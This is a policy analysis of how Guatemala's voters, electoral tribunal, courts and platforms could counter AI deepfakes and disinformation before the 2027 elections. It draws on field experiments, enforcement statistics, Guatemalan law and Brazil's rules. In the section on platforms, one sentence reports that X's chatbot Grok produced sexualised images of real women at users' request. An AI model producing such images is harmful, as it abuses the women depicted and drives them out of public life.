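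Then she phones a cousin who has worked on Tomás's campaign. In a small town, this form of lateral reading is the best verification method available, because it can reach Tomás himself within two or three calls. If the cousin doesn't answer, Ana can wait until morning and ask the representatives of Tomás's party at the polling station, who would probably know if he had withdrawn.

A presidential candidate's withdrawal would be easier to check. Every radio station would report a real one within the hour, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that the note was fake. It would be weaker evidence in a mayoral race, where a real withdrawal could go unreported because no journalist was awake to cover it.

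Suppose Ana reaches nobody and thinks there is an even chance that the note is real. If it is real and she votes for Tomás anyway, she wastes one vote. If it is fake and she forwards it, he may lose the votes of everyone who believes her. Forwarding is therefore the worse risk, even though she doesn't know whether the note is real. She can instead write in the group that nobody has confirmed it.

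Research supports that last step. In an experiment in India with about 5,100 people, Sumitra Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard showed participants false stories in imitation WhatsApp conversations. People believed a story less when another member of the chat disputed it, and citing a source usually made little difference. This is encouraging because relatives can reply in private groups that fact-checkers can't see. But an unsourced reply could also lead a group to doubt a true story.

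### Whether advice changes what people share

An accuracy prompt is a short question or reminder that makes people think about whether something is true before they share it. Ecuador Chequea's closing question to readers works the same way. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues tested accuracy prompts on Twitter in a study published in 2021. They sent private messages to more than 5,000 users who had shared links to two highly partisan sites, asking each to rate the accuracy of one headline. Over the next day, the users shared news from slightly better sources.

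These prompts have a small effect. Pennycook and Rand later pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10 per cent compared with no prompt. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tried to repeat one of the original experiments, on headlines about COVID-19. They found no effect among their first 701 participants and a small one after adding 882 more. Nearly all this research used news headlines, so it may not apply to voice notes from relatives.

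A small reduction in forwarding can matter if it applies each time people pass a message on. Suppose each person who receives a fake forwards it to 1.2 new people on average. For each original recipient, about 6.2 people receive it in the tenth round of forwarding. If advice leads everyone to forward 10 per cent less, the figure is 2.2. But if the advice reaches only one person in ten, average forwarding falls by 1 per cent and the figure is 5.6. The number of people who hear Acción Ciudadana's advice may therefore matter more than how well it is worded.

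Media literacy teaching has had mixed results, and the failures matter for Guatemala. In a 2020 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream from false news by 26.5 per cent in the United States and 17.5 per cent in a highly educated online sample in India, but had no effect in a sample from rural northern India.

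More intensive teaching can fail too. During India's 2019 election, Badrinathan sent teachers to homes in the state of Bihar to give lessons of about an hour that covered reverse image search and fact-checking sites. In the trial of 1,224 people, those who had the lesson were on average no better at identifying false stories afterwards, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at recognising false stories that favoured it.

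A longer course worked in a later trial by Badrinathan, Chauchard and two colleagues, which involved 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages in Bihar. The pupils who attended classes over four months became better at telling true from false information. The improvement was still there four months later and extended to political stories the course had not covered. Their parents improved too. Guatemala does not have time to teach most voters this way before June 2027, but it could begin before the following election.

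Advice can also make people doubt true information. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in both false and true information. Since most political clips are genuine, even a small loss of trust in each could outweigh the benefit of people believing fewer fakes.

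The wording of the advice can limit this damage. Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Hoes gave 3,919 Americans tips on distrusting false news, tips on recognising reliable news, or both. All three versions helped people tell true news from false. The tips on reliable news also made people accept and share more true stories, and raised their trust in traditional media. Müller and Choong likewise think awareness campaigns should address excessive suspicion. For Acción Ciudadana, a list of sources worth checking, with phone numbers and radio frequencies, would therefore be at least as useful as a list of warning signs.

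### Conditions in Guatemala

No published experiment seems to have tested how well Guatemalans detect deepfakes. The nearest local research is a survey by the firm DataLab, which Prensa Libre's *Informe sobre IA en Guatemala* (2026) describes as covering how people use AI and what they fear about it. The consultancy Futura Consult's country risk assessment, *informe de riesgos 2026* (2026), describes digital literacy in Guatemala as low. If so, Guess and colleagues' rural Indian sample may be a better guide to rural Guatemala than their American sample.

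Many of the methods also cost money. Prepaid phone packages often include WhatsApp, but visiting other websites uses up the customer's data. Lateral reading requires opening several pages, and a reverse image search requires uploading the image. It is free to pause or to ask the sender where the message came from, and Acción Ciudadana should put these methods first.

Guatemala has 22 Mayan languages, and K'iche' and Q'eqchi' each have about a million speakers. Forgers have less recorded speech to work with in these languages than in Spanish, so a convincing voice clone of a particular candidate is probably harder to make. That may change, because Meta released software in 2023 that generates speech in more than 1,100 languages, including several Mayan ones. A detector trained mostly on English could also easily mistake genuine K'iche' for a fake.

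Corrections should spread through the same channels and in the same languages as the fakes. A fact-checker can record a 30-second denial in Mam or Q'eqchi' that people can forward inside WhatsApp without opening a link. Local radio stations can broadcast it to people without data. Someone has to recruit trusted speakers of these languages before June, because it will be too late to find them the night before the vote.

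The country also has too few fact-checkers for the number of races. Only four news organisations took part in the Guatemala Leaks alliance in 2023, and voters in 2027 will choose mayors in 340 municipalities. If each of the four could investigate five local rumours in the last two days, they would cover 20 towns at most.

Some of Acción Ciudadana's partners could fill part of this gap. The local anti-corruption groups in the Mirador Electoral are likely to have the candidates' phone numbers, so they could do for a whole town what Ana's cousin might do for her. Candidates can also help by announcing in May the one place where they would publish any withdrawal, such as a particular radio programme. Voters could then check there instead of trying to judge a voice.

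## What the tribunal, the platforms and the law can do

Prensa Libre describes Acción Ciudadana's recommendations as advice for citizens. But a voter who receives a fake can't find out who paid to promote it, make a platform take it down or reach everyone else who heard it. The TSE, the platforms and the courts can do at least some of this. Whether they should do more depends on how well they use their current powers and what else they might use new ones for.

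### The TSE's measures by December 2026

In June 2026 the TSE announced an observatory against disinformation, according to Prensa Libre's *Campaña anticipada* (2026). In July it approached Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, about controlling social networks during the campaign, but it is unclear whether Meta agreed to anything. Prensa Libre's *Decisión Libre* (2026) reports that Pablo Portocarrero heads the TSE's unit for monitoring campaign advertising, which looks for premature campaigning and political attacks. Such a unit could do much more about paid smears like those of 2023 than about a voice note that people forward for free.

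The court also planned to let citizens report premature campaigning by sending photos, videos and links for its inspectorate to analyse, according to Díaz's *TSE prepara plataforma para denunciar campaña anticipada* (2026). In August, Canal Antigua's *TSE prepara aplicación móvil para reportar posibles infracciones electorales* (2026) reported that the mobile app was still in development and due in September. It is unclear whether it launched on time.

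This app could help against deepfakes, although the court designed it for something else. A member of a private WhatsApp group could send in a fake that fact-checkers would otherwise never see. If the inspectorate accepted voice notes and passed them on, fact-checkers might hear of a fake the evening it appeared. The difficulty would be volume, because if one in a thousand of Guatemala's about 10 million registered voters sent a single item, the inspectors would have 10,000 to go through.

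In October the TSE trained party representatives in the responsible use of social networks, including how to prevent disinformation and identify fake profiles, according to Prensa Libre's *TSE capacita a partidos políticos sobre uso de redes sociales para elecciones* (2026). Parties that run netcenters already know about fake profiles, but the training may help small parties whose volunteers forward things carelessly. It also makes it harder for any party to plead ignorance later. Prensa Libre's *TSE presenta mesa interinstitucional para coordinar la seguridad de las elecciones* (2026) reports that at the end of the month the court presented a board of several institutions to coordinate election security, with the general task of preventing and responding to risks.

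The TSE's proposed system for sending out preliminary results has nothing to do with AI, but it may be the measure most likely to blunt a forged election-night recording. The tribunal proposed it in August to succeed the TREP, which losing parties attacked in 2023. The proposal, which Canal Antigua reported alongside *Suman 195 expedientes por posible campaña anticipada* (2026), has seven steps and leaves the counting of votes by hand at each polling table. If voters know before June how the figures travel from the table to the screen, they will find it harder to believe a recording of a magistrate supposedly changing them. Voters could also misunderstand a new system, so the explanation has to come early and on the radio.

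### Premature campaigning as a test of enforcement

The TSE's handling of premature campaigning cases is a good indication of how it would cope with deepfakes, because those cases are easier. The suspect is usually the person shown in the advertisement, the evidence is public, and the electoral law has a specific penalty, refusal to register the person as a candidate. Someone who posts a deepfake hides their identity and may not belong to a party that the tribunal can punish.

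Parties complained in June about would-be candidates who paid for advertisements on Meta and Google. The court replied that it was documenting the cases, as Blanco (2026), in *Denuncian posible campaña anticipada en Meta y Google*, reports. The number of files then grew:

| Date in 2026 | Files | State of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 140 | Rising |
| 27 July | 150 | Under investigation |
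| 25 August | 195 | About 30 not yet notified to the people accused |
| 7 September | 196 | 95% concern social networks |
| 15 October | 259 | 183 against private individuals, 46 involving public officials |
| 9 November | More than 250 | Some closed, others awaiting evidence from the defence |

The July figure comes from Canal Antigua's *TSE mantiene abiertos 150 expedientes por supuesta campaña anticipada* (2026), which says officials were mainly concerned about promotion disguised as social or community events. By September, nearly all the cases were on social networks, according to a second Prensa Libre article headed *Campaña anticipada* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, since a politician who hands out toys in a village usually posts the pictures. The October figures come from a third *Campaña anticipada* article in Prensa Libre (2026), and the November figures come from Canal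 Antigua's *TSE registra más de 250 expedientes por denuncias sobre organizaciones y actores* (2026).

The court gained 119 files between 25 June and 15 October, or about one a day. But on 19 November, Prensa Libre's editorial *Ciudadanos al cuidado de la decisión ciudadana* (2026) complained that there was still no news of warnings or sanctions against parties for obvious premature campaigning.

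This doesn't yet prove that enforcement has failed. TSE magistrate Quelvin Jiménez said in August that the inspectorate was notifying the people accused and collecting their evidence, which any fair procedure requires. The court also can't apply the heaviest penalty until registration opens in early 2027, though it has warned that it may refuse some candidates. But it could already have issued warnings and fines. If it takes five months to decide whether a paid advertisement bearing a politician's name counts as campaigning, the same procedure will be useless against an anonymous recording released two days before the vote.

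A TSE decision may not be final either. In an October article, Prensa Libre expected politicians to test the court's supremacy against judicial rulings, and anyone refused registration can seek an *amparo*. Premature campaigning can keep a candidate off the ballot, as happened to Roberto Arzú, a presidential hopeful, in 2023. The court has more than 250 files registered and will have to show that it treats similar cases alike, or the rule against early advertising will become another way to choose who may run.

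### What Guatemalan law allows against a deepfake

The electoral law, which Congress last reformed extensively in 2016, has no rule written for deepfakes. The TSE can warn, fine, suspend or dissolve a party that breaks campaign rules. These penalties are of some use when a party posts a fake from its official account, as Sandra Torres's party did with the altered tally sheet in 2023, but of little use when a netcenter posts it and the party denies any connection.

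The penal code's offences against honour cover some fakes. If someone clones a candidate's voice to make her appear to admit taking drug money, she can accuse them of defamation, which carries two to five years in prison. But she normally has to bring the case herself and know whom to accuse, and a judgment would come long after the election.

These offences are a poor fit for a fake message announcing a candidate's withdrawal, which may be the most dangerous trick on the eve of a vote. If the message says he is withdrawing for the sake of his children, it accuses him of nothing and may even make him look noble. Fraud doesn't fit well either, because it covers the loss of money or property, and the candidate has lost votes. A prosecutor could try to treat the message as interference with the election, but would be stretching articles that Congress wrote for threats, vote-buying and obstruction.

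The law also has a gap on fabricated sexual images. The code punishes people who capture or reveal images of someone's body without consent, but a person who makes a deepfake hasn't captured an image of anyone's body. A court might accept a fabricated image as psychological violence under the 2008 law on violence against women, but an explicit provision would be far better for candidates.

Attorney General Gabriel García Luna has spoken of the "manipulation of information" as a possible crime. The penal code's offence of that name covers people who use computer records to hide or distort information needed for business, accounts or a duty to the state. A fake voice message imitating a candidate is hard to fit into that definition. García Luna may have meant something broader, but then his prosecutors need to explain which article they would use.

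In late 2026 Congress was considering the Ley Marco de Ciberseguridad, a framework law on cybersecurity. Canal Antigua's site reported on 9 November that deputies would take up ten objections to it the next day. Such laws normally protect networks and data, so this one would help against political deepfakes only if it also covered impersonation or false content. Clauses of that sort have been controversial in Guatemala. Congress passed a cybercrime law in August 2022 and shelved it within weeks, after journalists warned that prosecutors could use its provisions on online harassment to jail critics.

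A proper remedy would be to change the electoral law. The TSE has been collecting ideas, and one of its documents on reform proposals lists campaign media rules and party finance among its themes. But the electoral law has constitutional rank, so changing it requires the votes of two-thirds of Congress, or 107 of the 160 deputies, and a favourable opinion from the Constitutional Court. A change can't be counted on before June 2027.

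### What the platforms promise

In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Meta, Google, TikTok and X, signed a voluntary accord in Munich to act against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. It set no penalties and covered only 2024. The companies' own rules matter more, but they change often. The table gives the main ones as of 2025.

| Company | AI content in ordinary posts | Political advertising |
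|---|---|---|
| Meta | Labels AI content that it detects or that users declare. Removes false information about how to vote | Advertisers must declare realistic fakes of real people |
| TikTok | Users must label realistic AI content. Bans fakes of public figures endorsing a candidate | Banned |
| Google | YouTube users must declare realistic AI content. People can ask YouTube to remove imitations of their face or voice | Declaration required in countries where Google verifies election advertisers |
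| X | May label or remove deceptive media likely to cause serious harm or confusion. Users can add notes | Allowed only in some countries |

Most of the platforms' rules for ordinary posts apply worldwide, so a Guatemalan candidate can invoke them. Meta's are probably the most useful. Its rules on interference with voting cover false claims about whether a candidate is running and about when and where to vote. A fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn would therefore break Facebook's rules, even though it might not be a crime in Guatemala, and the candidate could ask Facebook to remove it without going to court.

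The advertising rules leave more gaps. Google's requirement applies only in countries on its list of those with verified election advertisers, and Guatemala was not on the list when Google introduced the rule in 2023. TikTok bans political advertising, but a party can still secretly pay influencers. Meta's requirement applies to Guatemalan campaigns that declare themselves as political advertisers, but a netcenter that spreads lies about a candidate won't declare itself honestly.

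Labels have the same weakness, since a forger won't declare the fake and can avoid watermarks. X depends heavily on notes written by users, which appear only after people who usually disagree have rated them helpful. That can take too long if a fake appears on the Saturday night before the vote. X also can't be relied on to protect women candidates. In early 2026 its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real women at users' request, and the company restricted it only after an international outcry.

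WhatsApp is the largest gap. Its encryption prevents Meta from reading messages, so none of the labelling rules for Facebook can work there. Since 2020, users have been able to forward a message that has already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time, which WhatsApp said reduced the spread of such messages by 70 per cent. The limit slows true and false messages alike, so nobody has to judge which are true. But a netcenter can easily get around it by uploading the recording again, which resets the count.

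It is unclear whether anyone enforces these rules in Guatemala. A moderator has to understand a joke about the mayor of a town of 20,000 people, perhaps in K'iche'. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, which raised doubts about how long it would pay fact-checkers elsewhere. The best reason for the TSE to approach Meta is that direct contact with the company would put it in a better position than a candidate using a complaint form.

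### Brazil's rules and their enforcement

Brazil has gone much further. Its electoral court, which can issue binding rules for each election, adopted AI rules in February 2024 and tightened them for 2026. The rules work roughly as follows.

1. Campaigns must state clearly that AI made or altered their content, and name the technology. In an audio clip the notice comes at the start, and on an image it takes the form of a visible mark. Ordinary touching-up of pictures and sound is exempt.
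2. Nobody may use a deepfake to help or harm a candidate, even with a label and even with the consent of the person it imitates. A candidate who does so can lose the candidacy or, after the election, the seat.
3. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, the 2026 rules also forbid new AI content that alters a candidate's image or voice.
4. Platforms must act against unlawful content when they detect it or receive notice of it. They share liability if they leave up unlabelled AI content during the campaign.

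In an ordinary dispute, a judge usually gives the platform at least 24 hours to comply with an order. For falsehoods about the voting process itself, a 2022 resolution gives platforms two hours, or one hour in the days around the vote, before heavy hourly fines begin. Once the court has ruled against an item, it can extend the order to identical copies without a new case. A slow court would still have acted too late against the Macri video in Buenos Aires, but one that acted within an hour might have limited the damage.

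The rules banned most uses of deepfakes in 2026, and enforcement was evidently active, but Lupa still found hundreds of deepfakes. There have been 403 electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020. Even if all of them came from 2026 and each dealt with a different post in Lupa's collection, they would cover little more than half of the nearly 770 posts that had no label. Some decisions cover several posts, and platforms remove some posts without an order, so the actual share of posts dealt with is unknown.

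The share of content without labels fell during the campaign, which suggests that some campaigns responded to the rules. Legitimate parties probably labelled more of their content while anonymous accounts kept posting without labels. Even this partial labelling would be useful, because it would separate people who can be held to account from those who are hiding.

The total ban on deepfakes seems to me the weakest part of the Brazilian model.

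A ban like Brazil's forbids harmless uses along with harmful ones. It would stop a Guatemalan candidate who speaks only Spanish from openly using a clone of her own voice to address voters in K'iche'. A rule against fakes presented as real would allow this.

Guatemala would also struggle to copy Brazil's enforcement. Brazil has more than 200 million people, and in 2024 its Supreme Court blocked X for over a month until the company obeyed its orders. Guatemala has fewer than a tenth as many people, so a platform has less to lose there by ignoring a fine. Brazil's electoral court already had years of experience and clear authority to regulate campaigns, while Guatemala's magistrates are new to the job.

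### The free-expression objection

Any power to remove false content can also be used to remove true content that someone calls false. Guatemalan authorities have already abused their legal powers against journalists. Police arrested José Rubén Zamora, the founder of the newspaper elPeriódico, in July 2022. In early 2023 a judge ordered an investigation of nine of the paper's journalists and columnists over their coverage of his case, and the paper closed that May. A law against electoral deepfakes would have given the prosecutors in these cases another possible charge.

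An honest court could also do damage by ruling in a hurry. Suppose candidates ask the TSE to remove 20 damaging recordings in the last two days of the campaign, that half are fake, and that its experts judge 80 per cent of each kind correctly. The court would remove eight fakes and two genuine recordings, and the two fakes it left online would seem to have official approval. If one of the genuine recordings was a corrupt candidate's confession, removing it the day before the vote would give that candidate the liar's dividend.

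Those who want stronger rules can reply that doing nothing also silences people. Women who leave social networks because of sexual abuse lose their say in the campaign, and a candidate whose cloned voice announces her withdrawal appears to say something she never said. They can also point to Guatemala's new attorney general and new TSE as a reason for some hope about 2027, but a new law would outlast the officials who first apply it. Erazo and Texaj's study for International IDEA (2026) describes the task before the election as rebuilding trust, certainty and legitimacy, and a vague new offence would undermine all three.

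Inter-American human rights law allows some limits on election speech. Guatemala has asked what standards states should apply to prevent violence, hate speech and disinformation around elections. In its response, a free-expression centre at Argentina's Universidad de Palermo accepts that protecting the independence of electoral authorities can be a legitimate aim, but insists that measures affecting human rights meet further conditions. The American Convention on Human Rights generally forbids prior censorship but allows penalties afterwards if a law defines them clearly and they are necessary to protect other people's rights or public order. A ban on "false information" would probably fail that test, while a rule against knowingly passing off a fabricated voice as a candidate's real one has a much better chance of meeting it.

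ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, takes a similar position in *Inteligência artificial e eleições*, a report it published with a regional alliance. In it, Brito (2025) calls regulation necessary but insufficient. She warns that laws that only ban content or criminalise the technology do not work against such a complex problem and can be used for censorship. She would require labels on AI-made political content, due process when platforms remove posts, independent audits and specific action against attacks on women. She also notes that AI makes campaigning cheaper for candidates long excluded from politics, which is another argument against a total ban.

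Her case for "insufficient" rests on weaknesses that AI exploits and labelling rules don't repair, such as inequality, concentrated media ownership and fragile institutions. The argument fits Guatemala well, but it can become an excuse for delay, because reducing inequality takes decades while a country can require labels in a few months. Brazil's experience supports both halves of her claim. Labelling appears to have improved under the rules, but people still used a table of false numbers to dispute the election result.

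### Steps that need no new law

The TSE could do several useful things before June without deciding what people may say. Candidates must withdraw formally, so the TSE's own registry should show whether a withdrawal is real. If the TSE staffed its existing short telephone number, 1580, through the night before the vote, in the main Mayan languages as well as Spanish, a voter without mobile data could check a reported withdrawal in one call. The TSE could give the same answer to local radio stations.

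The tribunal could ask Meta for a named contact who answers within hours when someone posts a false voting date or a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn, both of which Meta's rules already cover. It should publish every request it makes, with the reason, so that journalists can see whether it is protecting voters or politicians. It could also ask parties to sign a commitment to label AI content and name the accounts they pay. Parties would break these promises, but the Mirador Electoral could then report which parties had done so.

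Judges should require a prosecutor who wants to open ballot boxes or halt the count because of a recording to first show where it came from, hand over the original file and let the TSE's experts examine it. The Supreme Court could recommend this to judges before the campaign begins. This rule would not restrict anyone's speech, and would make a forged recording much less useful to anyone who wants to overturn the vote.
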